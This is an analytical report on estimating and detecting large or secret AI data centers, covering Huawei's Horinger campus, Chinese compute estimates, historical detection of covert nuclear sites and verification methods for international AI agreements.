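The campus has a West, a South and a North zone, all with nearly identical three-story buildings. The cooling equipment on their roofs differs greatly, which an estimate of power from floor area would miss. In a picture from August 18, 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and several small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. The roofs in the South zone are crowded with cooling equipment. Because AI racks need so much more cooling than ordinary ones, Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left it out.

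That was a reasonable choice, but the North zone could still change. Its cooling equipment had stayed the same for at least six months, which is not long on this campus. Building 4 in the South zone was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and Epoch AI's timeline doesn't show those towers in place until March 2026.

The other two zones have four finished buildings with dense cooling. Epoch AI's cooling model puts their total IT power at 286 MW, and the analysts judge that three of the four are running.

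| Building | Zone | Estimated IT power in use | Running since | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 42 MW | June 2025 | Color ghosts on fans, later vapor above towers |
| 4 | South | 45 MW | May 2026 | Color ghosts on fans, parked cars |
| 5 | South | 83 MW | August 2026 | Color ghosts on fans |
| 2 | West | 46 MW | December 2026 (projected) | Local notice of completion |

The column adds up to 216 MW rather than 286 MW because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use. That is the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area, which includes other companies' data centers, so the rate in Huawei's own buildings could be higher or lower.

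The evidence is strongest for Building 1, where two different signs appeared nine months apart. It is weakest for Building 5, which accounts for almost half of the 170 MW that Epoch AI counts as running. Moving fans show that some of its cooling was on in August, but not whether the building was full or still filling up. The analysts were more careful with Building 4 in March. They saw a crane still over the roof and no vapor, so they didn't count the building until May.

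For Building 2, a local government announcement partly made up for the lack of permits. It reported a "completion acceptance filing" around September 23, 2026, and Epoch AI added three months to that date for fitting out the servers.

Construction took much longer than the 12 months that SemiAnalysis calls routine in China. Building 1 started running 20 months after land clearing and Building 5 after 34. These times are long partly because workers cleared all three zones at once, well before they started some of the buildings. But Epoch AI estimates that buildings took about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation.

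### From megawatts to Ascend chips

Huawei's documents indicate that the campus uses "hypernode" servers, which are mainly for training and running large models. To work out which chips are in them, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed a lag of four months between sale and use. Building 1 was running by June 2025, so its chips should have been sold by about February. They estimated that it has a mix of the older Ascend 910B and the newer 910C, mostly the latter, and that the other buildings have only 910Cs.

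For the three running buildings, the calculation goes roughly as follows:

224 MW of IT power from the cooling model × 0.76 of racks in use = 170 MW

170 MW ≈ 105,000 Ascend 910Cs (162 MW) + 8,000 Ascend 910Bs (8 MW)

105,000 × 0.76 H100-equivalents per 910C ≈ 80,000 H100-equivalents

The two factors are both 0.76 by coincidence. The 910Bs add a little compute, and the published total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

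Cottier and Bye checked the result against total sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them. Huawei could plausibly put that share of its best chips on its flagship campus, but 20% would also be plausible, so the check rules out only a very large error.

On these figures, Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 but 18% of its IT power. The percentages differ because Colossus 2's chips provide almost 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Horinger's provide fewer than 500. Cottier and Bye describe Horinger as having less than a tenth of Colossus 2's capacity, which is likely but not certain, since the interval runs from 3% to 13%. We can be much more confident that Horinger is far behind, because even at the top of the interval Colossus 2 would have about eight times Horinger's capacity.

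### Why the interval is so wide

If errors in the power estimate follow a log-normal distribution, Epoch AI's usual 80% range, a factor of 1.4 either way, widens to a factor of about 1.54 for a 90% interval. Power alone would then give

81,000 ÷ 1.54 ≈ 53,000 to 81,000 × 1.54 ≈ 125,000

The published interval is wider than this, especially at the lower end. If the errors are independent, the power estimate accounts for only about 40% of the variance on a logarithmic scale. The other 60% must come from the assumptions about chip type, chip performance, the share of racks in use and whether each building is running. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each could matter.

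| Change to the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| None | 81,000 |
| Every rack is full | 107,000 |
| The chips are the same mix as at Huawei's Wuhu campus | 46,000 |
| Building 5 is not yet running | 41,000 |
| All the chips are Nvidia H20s, as at Alibaba's Zhangbei site | 32,000 |

The type of chip is probably the largest contributor. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that site's power at 169 MW, almost exactly the same as Horinger's, but its computing capacity at only 32,000 H100-equivalents, because the site seems to use H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI also added H20s to its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus, which suggests that Huawei doesn't always fill its own buildings with its own chips.

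If the chip isn't the 910C, the estimate should probably be lower, since the likely alternatives give less computing capacity per megawatt. This helps explain why the interval extends proportionally further below the estimate than above it. The 40% would understate the importance of power if the cooling model, which Epoch AI tuned mainly on American sites, is less accurate for Chinese equipment. On the day it revised Wuhu, Epoch AI also cut its estimate for Horinger from 89,000 H100-equivalents to 81,000, mostly because it lowered its power estimate from 184 to 170 MW.

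Building 6, now under construction in the South zone, could test the cooling model. It can reportedly support 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips. From that chip count, Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 MW in early 2028 with 76% of its racks in use, or about 178 MW when full. For Building 5, the cooling model implies about 109 MW when full. If the cooling equipment that appears on Building 6 implies a capacity near 178 MW, the model will have matched a figure that nobody used to tune it.

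Newer buildings may not always provide more computing capacity per megawatt. In the same projection, Building 6 would add only about 270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, little more than half of what the 910C buildings provide.

### Estimates for the whole of China

Published estimates of China's data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15, according to Everlyn and colleagues. Misjudging cooling equipment couldn't produce a gap that large, so the estimates must be counting different things. SemiAnalysis's figures show how easily this can happen. It tracks more than 1,000 facilities run by over 60 operators and estimates China's existing capacity at more than 24 GW. About 20 GW more has a delivery date, and another 30 GW or so has only been announced. Adding all three gives about 74 GW, three times the existing capacity. Vacancy is also high, so an estimate of the capacity in use would be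 well below 24 GW.

Company accounts help a great deal in the United States but cover much less of the Chinese market. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, occupies about a fifth of China's data-center capacity, but it is private and rents nearly all of it. Only two Chinese data-center landlords have shares listed in the United States, and they won barely a third of the orders from ByteDance and Alibaba between 2024 and 2026.

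Most of the 24 GW is probably not for AI. At Horinger's ratio of computing capacity to power, the 2.7 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimated for China would need less than 6 GW.

Counting sites is no easier. In 2024, Sinocities put the number of data centers at about 400 but said the true number might be nearer 700. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge*, published in June 2025 by the data company Strider and the American nonprofit Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), mapped only AI data centers. It identified 207 with Chinese owners, of which 106 were operating and 101 had only been announced. Two of the 207 were abroad, in Indonesia and the Philippines. A researcher at an institute linked to the Chinese government had counted more than 250 built or under construction by mid-2024.

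Strider searched Chinese-language sources for sites described as an "intelligence computing center" or "supercomputing center" and then checked that official sources mentioned uses such as deep learning. This is a good way to find projects that local governments want to advertise. It could miss a site described in plainer terms, as when China Daily called Huawei's project a cloud data center. It can't find a secret site, because every entry needed a public announcement.

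Most of the sites on the map are also small. Strider and SCSP found 750 exaflops (quintillions of operations per second) of existing or announced capacity at 184 sites. The average site has about 2,000 H100-equivalents if those are 8-bit operations, or about 4,000 if they are 16-bit. Horinger has 20 to 40 times as much as the average site, so counting the sites on such a map is a very poor way to estimate China's computing capacity.

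Local electricity statistics provide a check independent of announcements and cooling equipment. Ulanqab, a city east of Hohhot, used 4 billion kilowatt-hours for internet data services in the first half of 2026, 85% more than a year earlier, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of about 920 MW over the 181 days.

The landlord VNET has a large campus there, which Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts at 221 MW of IT power. At a peak PUE of 1.4 and typical loads, it would draw 190 to 250 MW on average, or at most about a quarter of the city's total. The rest must go to other data centers, including ordinary ones, since Apple and Huawei also have sites in the city. An observer who had studied only the VNET campus would know from the city's total that most of the load was elsewhere.

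### The gigawatt site attributed to Z.ai

In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the AI company Z.ai had finished building a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. TechNode's *Z.ai completes construction of a 1GW-class AI data center using Chinese chips* (2026) repeated this as fact, but Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* attributes Bloomberg's information to one unnamed person, who didn't give the site's location, cost or construction dates.

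A working site of that size would be one of the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists only one operating site above 1,000 MW, Amazon's at New Carlisle. The Chinese sites below are far smaller.

| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | 53,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 |
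| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | 32,000 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 MW | 48,000 |

Together they have 875 MW, less than the single site that Bloomberg described.

Z.ai almost certainly doesn't have the chips to use a gigawatt. It has been on a US blacklist since January 2025 and can't legally buy Nvidia chips, so Huawei is its most likely supplier. At about 1,544 W per chip, 1 GW of IT power would run 648,000 Ascend 910Cs, or 71% of all the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026. If the gigawatt is facility power, the site would still need about half of all those sold. Bloomberg's source also said that Z.ai had several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each, and a cluster of 10,000 needs only about 15 MW. So the gigawatt is probably what the buildings and their power supply can support, with chips installed in only a small part of the buildings.

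Buildings of this kind are weaker evidence of computing capacity in China than in the United States. American developers often have chips on order but have to wait for electricity. In China, electricity is plentiful and chips are scarce, so a finished hall with a full set of cooling towers may stay partly empty for a long time.

Nobody seems to have publicly located the Z.ai site in satellite images. Cottier and Bye describe a broad search of China's main data-center hubs and name only the VNET and Wuhu campuses as likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But they compared computing capacity, so a nearly empty gigawatt campus would not have ranked high. Z.ai may instead be a tenant on a campus that analysts know by its landlord's name, as ByteDance may be at VNET's. The gigawatt may also be the total for several sites.

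If the gigawatt site is a single campus, it should be easy to see. The four dense buildings at Horinger average about 72 MW each, so a gigawatt would take 14 buildings of that size. Free satellite images would show a dozen or more large new roofs close together, and a local government may have published completion notices like the one for Building 2. Local electricity figures would not help much while the halls are mostly empty. The site would be a good test of blind search, because the searchers would know roughly what to look for and when it was finished, but not where in China it is.

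## How quickly hidden construction was noticed in the past

No government or researcher has publicly reported finding a large secret AI data center, so we can only measure detection delays for other kinds of construction. The closest cases are two uranium plants in Iran, a reactor in Syria, missile silos in China and a suspected uranium plant in North Korea. Foreign intelligence services usually noticed these sites well before the public heard of them, so each case has two delays, one until an intelligence service noticed the site and one until the public did.

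### Natanz, Iran

Natanz is a plant for gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, at higher concentrations, for bombs. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) dates the start of construction to 2000, and Iran Watch to 2001. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, revealed the site in August 2002 but wrongly said it was for producing nuclear fuel.

American analysts seem to have known about Natanz before the Iranian exiles announced it. *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Jeffrey Lewis, Arms Control Wonk, 2006) quotes a trade-press report from December 2002, in which Western officials said the analysts' suspicions had been growing stronger for about a year, based on reconnaissance images and Iran's purchases. By mid-2002 the United States had given the coordinates to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate. Lewis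 thinks somebody then leaked the information to the exiles. That is plausible, but the evidence for early notice comes largely from officials who had a reason to deny that Iran had surprised them. The first warning may also have come from a person rather than an image, since the CIA reportedly had a source inside the network that supplied Iran's centrifuge technology.

Albright and Hinderstein, two analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, a nonprofit in Washington, publicly identified the site. They started with the exiles' rough location and found the site in a commercial archive picture from September 16, 2002 (*The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz*, 2003). It showed two underground halls, each about 190 by 170 m. Allowing about one square metre per machine, they estimated that the halls could hold 50,000 centrifuges.

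The timing of the picture helped, because by December Iran was already covering some of the buried structures with earth, according to a State Department spokesman quoted by the Carnegie Endowment. An analyst who first looked a few years later would have had much less to measure. Iran acknowledged the site in February 2003, and visiting IAEA officials found about 160 centrifuges running without uranium.

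### Fordow, Iran

In March 2003, Albright and Hinderstein warned that Iran could fairly quickly build a small centrifuge plant that would be extremely difficult to detect. Iran had probably already started one at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Fordow has room for about 3,000 centrifuges, 6% of the number they estimated for Natanz.

The United States, Britain and France revealed the site on September 25, 2009, four days after Iran mentioned a new plant in a letter to the IAEA, according to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said they had known about the site for several years, which suggests they learned of it in 2006 or 2007. They refused to give the year or say what first alerted them. They said they had been looking for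 a second, secret plant because inspectors were watching Natanz, which made such a plant the obvious route to a bomb.

They also said they had kept quiet because such a site "could have multiple uses" early in construction, and they wanted to wait until its purpose was undeniable.

Commercial satellites had photographed the site of the Fordow enrichment plant, near Qom, long before the plant was publicly revealed. Brannan (2009), in *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, compared the archived images. There were no tunnels in February 2000. By June 2004 there were two covered tunnel entrances and a pile of excavated earth, and little had changed by January 2006. In June 2007 there were construction materials beside the entrances. *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) describes an image found later, which showed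 no new work on June 10, 2006. Brannan concluded that construction of the plant had begun between June 2006 and June 2007, and that the older tunnels were probably built for something else.

That conclusion was reasonable but apparently wrong by four or five years. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents. Albright, Pabian and Stricker use it in *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* to argue that work on the plant began as early as 2002, as part of a weapons program. Iran denies that the plant was ever meant for weapons. But the archive's tunnel diagrams match the entrances in the satellite images, which is good evidence that the early tunnels and the later plant were one project. The images had correctly shown when work stopped and resumed, but they couldn't show what the tunnels were for.

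### Al Kibar, Syria

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert, with North Korean help, in about 2001. The *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) describes American intelligence's slow progress toward finding it. In 2001 the agencies had signs of dealings between North Korean nuclear organizations and senior Syrians. By 2003 they judged the dealings were probably nuclear. In 2005 they learned of a joint project somewhere in the Dayr az Zawr region. If that meant the whole province, they had to search about 33,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Belgium.

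The search of satellite images found a large unidentified building near the Euphrates. Analysts then checked older images, but the only good one showed a building that already looked finished. The agencies couldn't identify it as a reactor because it had no large electricity supply, ventilation or cooling system on the outside, and a light roof and thin outer walls hid the shape of the reactor hall.

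They could not do so until spring 2007, when they obtained dozens of photographs taken on the ground, some of them inside the building. Analysts matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls to the overhead pictures. The photographs showed a type of reactor vessel that only North Korea had built in the previous 35 years.

The photographs apparently came through Israel. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* describes the head of Israel's intelligence service bringing the news to the White House and calls the discovery a stunning coup. Robert Gates, the US defense secretary at the time, later called the episode a significant failure by American agencies. Both descriptions are fair. Israel found out before the reactor ran, but only shortly before. When its aircraft destroyed the building on September 6, 2007, perhaps weeks or months of testing remained. American officials publicly confirmed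 on April 24, 2008 that it had been a reactor, and said they had waited for fear of starting a wider war.

### China's missile silos

In 2021, outside analysts working mainly from commercial satellite images discovered 120 silos for long-range missiles under construction near Yumen, in the desert of Gansu province (Lewis and Eveleth, *Chinese ICBM Silos*, 2021). Lewis and Eveleth spent weeks going through satellite images, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *China is building more than 100 new missile silos* (2021).

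Analysts knew what to look for because China puts a distinctive shelter over each silo during construction, and they had already seen the same shelters at a missile training area. The shelters hid the holes but made the sites easy to recognize. Near-daily satellite images with 3 m resolution were sharp enough to show the shelters and wide enough to cover the whole silo field, which spans about 1,800 square kilometres. A typical high-resolution image covers only about 78 square kilometres, so at least 24 would have been needed to cover the field.

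Finding the first Chinese missile silo field made others easier to find, and three groups announced three fields in six weeks. *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) dates the disclosure of the Yumen field to June 30, of a second field near Hami to July 26, and of a possible third in Inner Mongolia to August 12.

The analysts first said that work at Yumen had begun after February 2021, then found earlier construction in older pictures and moved the date back to March 2020. They also couldn't tell how many silos would hold missiles. Lewis suspected that China was building more silos than missiles, and the United States had once planned 4,600 shelters for 200 missiles. An outsider looking at a finished data hall has much the same problem, because the hall may be only partly full of chips.

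### Kangson, North Korea

Kangson, on the edge of Pyongyang, shows how long an identification can stay in dispute. Commercial images show a large hall going up there in about 2002. American intelligence reportedly began to suspect later that decade that it was an enrichment plant. The magazine The Diplomat, with help from Lewis's team, made the location public only in July 2018. One clue was that snow did not settle on the hall's roof as it did on nearby buildings, which suggested that the hall was heated.

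Many kinds of factory have warm roofs, so a warm roof at Kangson does not show that the site enriches uranium. In December 2020 Olli Heinonen, a former head of inspections at the IAEA, argued that the site was more likely to make centrifuge parts than to enrich uranium. In September 2024 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking among centrifuges, and the IAEA said the hall they showed was consistent with Kangson's main building. This makes enrichment the much more likely explanation, but no inspector has been inside.

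### The delays compared

Fordow has two rows because its delay depends on which start date one uses.

| Site | Work began | An intelligence service noticed | The public learned | Delay to notice | Delay to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | About late 2001 | August 2002 | Up to 2 years | 1 to 2.5 years |
| Al Kibar | About 2001 | 2005 or 2006 | April 2008 | 4 to 5 years | About 7 years |
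| Fordow, from the first tunnels | 2002 | Probably 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | 4 to 5 years | About 7 years |
| Fordow, from the renewed work | Mid-2006 to mid-2007 | Probably 2006 or 2007 | September 2009 | Perhaps a year or less | 2 to 3 years |
| Yumen | March 2020 | Not public | June 2021 | Unknown | 15 months |
| Hami | March 2021 | Not public | July 2021 | Unknown | 4 months |
| Kangson | About 2002 | Reportedly late 2000s | July 2018 | 5 years or more | About 16 years |

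The delay before a site was noticed is a better measure of how hard it was to find than the delay before it was disclosed, which also includes months or years in which governments chose to say nothing. Even the delay before notice can make observers seem more capable than they were, because at Al Kibar intelligence agencies needed another year or two to work out what the building was.

The analysts who found Al Kibar knew from other intelligence which region to search. For Natanz, public analysts started from the exiles' tip. Nobody outside government knows how Fordow was discovered. Only the silo fields seem to have been found by searching images without a tip about the location, and they consisted of more than a hundred identical objects in a grid in open desert, which are much easier to spot than a single building.

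An archived image helped very little until someone had a reason to look at it. For example, the entrances at Fordow appear in a commercial image taken more than five years before the site was disclosed. Once a site was known, archives were very useful for working out dates.

These are only six sites, and their circumstances differ too much for an average to be meaningful. Satellite imagery has also improved greatly since 2002, when nobody could buy near-daily pictures of a whole desert. The older delays therefore probably overstate how long detection would take today, at least for sites built above ground.

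### The sites that nobody found

The table has a more serious bias in the other direction, survivorship bias. It can include only sites that somebody found, so it leaves out any project that stayed hidden, and those would have had the longest delays.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 100 secret sites break ground on the same day, each has the same chance of discovery every month, and the true average delay is D years. After T years,

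share found = 1 − e^(−T/D)

average delay among those found = D − T × e^(−T/D) ÷ (1 − e^(−T/D))

With D and T both equal to 8 years, observers have found 63 of the 100 sites, after an average of 3.3 years. The other 37 are still hidden. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that discovery takes 3.3 years on average, when the true average is 8 years.

Fordow is a real example of this problem. Albright and colleagues write that, as far as they can tell, Western intelligence did not know about the original project until 2018. Without the archive, the table would have only the second Fordow row, and the site would seem to have been detected fairly quickly. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10*, the disclosure of Fordow left the IAEA especially concerned that similar sites remained undisclosed.

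Some quick finds are probably missing as well. An intelligence service that notices a site early may keep quiet to protect its source, or a government may privately persuade the builder to stop. Including these cases would shorten the average delay, but outsiders can't count them, and they can't count the sites that stayed hidden either.

### How a data center differs from a nuclear site

An observer has less time to detect a secret data center than there was to detect Al Kibar, which took about six years to build. A large data center commonly takes one to three. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* defines large-scale use of AI chips as running thousands of them for several months, so a secret site could complete such use within half a year of opening. If construction takes 18 months, the observer has about two years from the first clearing of the land to find the site before then.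 The silo fields were discovered within two years of the start of work, and Natanz probably was too, but Al Kibar was not, nor was Fordow if one counts from the first tunnels.

On the other hand, a data center produces much stronger signals. Albright and Hinderstein calculate that a secret centrifuge plant with a capacity of 10,000 separative work units a year, the standard measure of enrichment, could supply about three bombs a year. Suppose its centrifuges are very inefficient and use 500 kilowatt-hours per unit, about ten times as much as modern commercial ones. The plant's average draw is then

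10,000 × 500 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 570 kW

or about 0.6 MW. A data center with 100 MW of IT power typically draws more than 100 times as much, and nearly all of it comes out as heat.

The reactor at Al Kibar would have released perhaps 25 MW of heat, more than a centrifuge plant, but the heat would have been piped into the Euphrates. The reactor never ran, so there was no heat to detect. An AI data center with that little visible cooling would have to be small or get rid of its heat in some unusual way. The failure to recognize Al Kibar from above is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with a typical 100 MW site, though it is a better guide for a site cooled with river water.

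Procurement records could help reveal both hidden reactors and hidden data centers. In 2002 North Korean officials were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria, including a component for a gas-cooled reactor, which very few buyers would need for an innocent purpose. Building a data center leaves many more records, but each is less suspicious because ordinary companies buy the same equipment.

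A secret AI data center is also harder to recognize than a gas-cooled graphite reactor, which has almost no lookalikes once somebody has seen inside. Many other buildings resemble an AI data center, including ordinary data centers. Its steady power draw is not distinctive either, since Koopmanschap and Barten note that a constant 10 MW load also fits paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital campuses. A government could admit that the building is a data center and deny only that it is for AI, whereas Syria had to deny that its building was a reactor at all.

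Nuclear material also leaves evidence that is very hard to remove. Syria demolished the ruins of Al Kibar, buried them and put up a new building on top, but IAEA inspectors who took samples there in 2008 still found particles of processed uranium. AI chips leave no comparable physical trace of what they computed. If the owner moves them out before an inspection, the inspectors may still find cooling and power equipment far too large for an ordinary building.

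### Baker's lessons from nuclear verification

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is the most direct study of this comparison. It reviews treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind of agreement, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure, but weaker, earlier systems did fail. The IAEA's older inspections concentrated on the sites that countries had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections.

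Baker argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying rules on AI chips would be no worse than those governments managed in verifying nuclear agreements. This preparation includes developing ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and setting up a limited early system that governments can strengthen later. He points out that every strong nuclear verification system grew out of a weaker one, and that the failure in Iraq persuaded governments to tighten inspections.

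This is encouraging about chips whose location inspectors already know, but it is weaker evidence about hidden ones. "No known major failure" has the same survivorship bias as the table, because it leaves out any failure that nobody discovered. Learning from failures also takes time. The IAEA was unaware of Fordow for about seven years, and AI chips and the systems that run on them change far more in that time than centrifuges do.

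In Baker's account, satellites also play a modest role in the search for secret nuclear plants. The IAEA relies heavily on tips volunteered by national intelligence agencies, which draw on spies as well as satellites, and then investigates the suspect site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Baker co-wrote, similarly bases its checks for hidden data centers on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. The history of Al Kibar supports that ranking, but the silo fields are a reason not to overstate it, since two researchers needed only weeks to find them in commercial satellite images.

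Once a tip leads the IAEA to a suspect site, its newer agreements make it much easier for inspectors to ask to go inside, but no international body has the right to request such access to data centers.

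## Whether a large secret data center in a remote country would be noticed

Whether outsiders would notice a secret data center in another country depends mostly on its size, because without a right to inspect the site they have to detect it from a distance. A foreign intelligence service would probably notice a 150 MW site by the time it opened, even in a remote country, though the public might take much longer to learn of it. A 1 MW site looks much like a small hospital from outside, so observers would probably need an informant or a sales record to find it.

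### How small a site each method can find

Koopmanschap and Barten judge how well the main search methods work on data centers of four sizes. They assume about 1 kilowatt per H100, so the sizes correspond to roughly 100, 10, 1 and 0.1 MW. The table gives two verdicts for each method at each size, the first for a builder who makes no effort to hide and the second for one who does.

| Method | Access needed | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
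|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | None | Works / partly | Works / fails | Fails / fails | Fails / fails |
| Aircraft and drones | Airspace | Works / partly | Works / fails | Partly / fails | Fails / fails |
| Power monitoring | The utility's cooperation | Works / partly | Partly / fails | Partly / fails | Fails / fails |

How easily satellite images would reveal a data center depends on its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant, but its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of big towers beside such a small building would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would typically use air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits in a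 12 m container with ordinary air-conditioning units, which 43% of American commercial buildings also have.

Only 3% of small buildings have cooling towers, but in a country with 200,000 small buildings, that would still leave 6,000 to check. Most of those towers would be smaller than a data center's, but an analyst would need sharp images to tell, and would first have to decide which buildings to photograph. Automated searches may not help much for buildings this small. The construction detector GeoWATCH discards areas below 7,200 square metres, so it would flag a 2,000-square-metre building only if the builder disturbed a lot of ground around it.

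Koopmanschap and Barten give no size limits for two other methods. Intercepting a site's communications is unpromising because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so they can be used to help confirm a suspicion, especially about an underground hall, but not to search a country. Documents and informants have no sharp size limit either, although a smaller site employs fewer people and leaves fewer records.

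Physical signs depend on megawatts and not on computing capacity, so the limits in the table will move as chips improve. Ten megawatts of IT power can already run B300 chips worth about 12,400 H100-equivalents. If performance per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, the same 10 MW will support about ten times as much in five years:

1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5

An observer who could find every site above 10 MW would then miss sites ten times as capable as those that escape detection today.

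### Where the 10 MW limit comes from

Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect sites above 10 MW. They base this on a data-center classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. They report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

This is thin evidence for a limit at 10 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be 4 MW or 9 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how many larger sites it contained, which matters because a perfect score on a few sites proves little. If a classifier recognizes all of n sites, the lowest true recognition rate still consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

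0.05^(1/n)

or 74% for 10 sites and 90% for 30.

A bigger problem is that a classifier labels only the images it is given, and finding a data center in a country is much harder than recognizing one in an image. A perfect recognition rate also doesn't show how many warehouses and factories the classifier would wrongly flag, and in a national search these false positives would far outnumber the real finds. The Federation of American Scientists limits its guide mainly to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

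Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their number comes from a single analysis and that more effort might find smaller sites. Ten megawatts is a fair guess at the size below which an analyst may fail to recognize an undisguised data center in a sharp image, but "reliably" is too strong a word for a search without a lead.

### What an undetected site could do

Missing a small site matters only if the site can do something important. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed AI agreements that would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of operations. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. The time a hidden site needs to reach one of them is

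time = operation limit ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second × utilization)

where utilization is the share of their peak performance that the chips achieve in practice. The table assumes 40%.

| Size of hidden site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 4 years |
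| 1,000 | 15 days | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

Satellites could do a lot to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, because only a very large site could exceed it within months. A 1 MW site could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks, so satellites could do little to enforce that one. The proposal with the lower limit would also require monitoring clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which are far smaller than any method in the first table can find.

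### What researchers expect

Epoch AI thinks large AI data centers are hard to hide. That is believable for the sites in its database, but few of those sites' owners were trying to hide the buildings themselves.

Papers on verifying AI agreements are more cautious because they assume that a government is deliberately cheating. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for warnings that are "early", coming before the cheater gains a meaningful advantage, and "reliable", meaning that cheating is very likely to trigger them. The paper says satellites, energy data, customs records and financial intelligence could plausibly reveal large-scale AI infrastructure, but it lists a way to evade each of them. It proposes combining methods so that each covers gaps in the others.

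*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, because the chips come from a narrow supply chain and better methods of distributed training will let many separate data centers work as one. According to the paper, it may be necessary to monitor even relatively small sites, since several clusters of around 5,000 chips might carry out a large training run together. Tracking is clearly the better approach for new chips, but it helps less with chips that manufacturers have already sold to buyers nobody can identify.

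*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests getting documents from data-center suppliers and checking declared data centers for hidden rooms. It also suggests looking for unexplained economic, scientific or military effects of AI, though by the time those appeared, the owner would already have benefited from the hidden site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 mechanisms, including a group for finding covert projects, and ranks them by informally weighing their costs and benefits. These are informed opinions about which methods are promising, and they don't establish how often any method would find a secret site.

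In *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to control AI chips and delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. A supplement on covert projects gives the most specific estimate, that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the scenario. They would find most of these in data centers too large to hide and trace the rest through manufacturers' customer records.

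The remaining 1.5% is still a lot of computing capacity. If the world has 44 to 67 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, 1.5% is 660,000 to 1 million. The same capacity in B300s would fill five to eight sites with 100 MW of IT power each. The agreement in the scenario comes in the late 2020s, when 1.5% of the world's capacity would be larger.

Koopmanschap and Barten used public data to estimate a rough bound of about a million out of 20 million, or 5%. The AI Futures Project's share is probably lower because the project assumes that both governments can see company records and send auditors. An outside observer can do neither, so the 98.5% figure is a poor guide to what open-source intelligence could achieve.

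The project also calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn the hidden 1.5% into a decisive advantage. This estimate depends on how much computing a dangerous AI needs. It does not cover when the chips would be discovered, which might happen much sooner or not at all.

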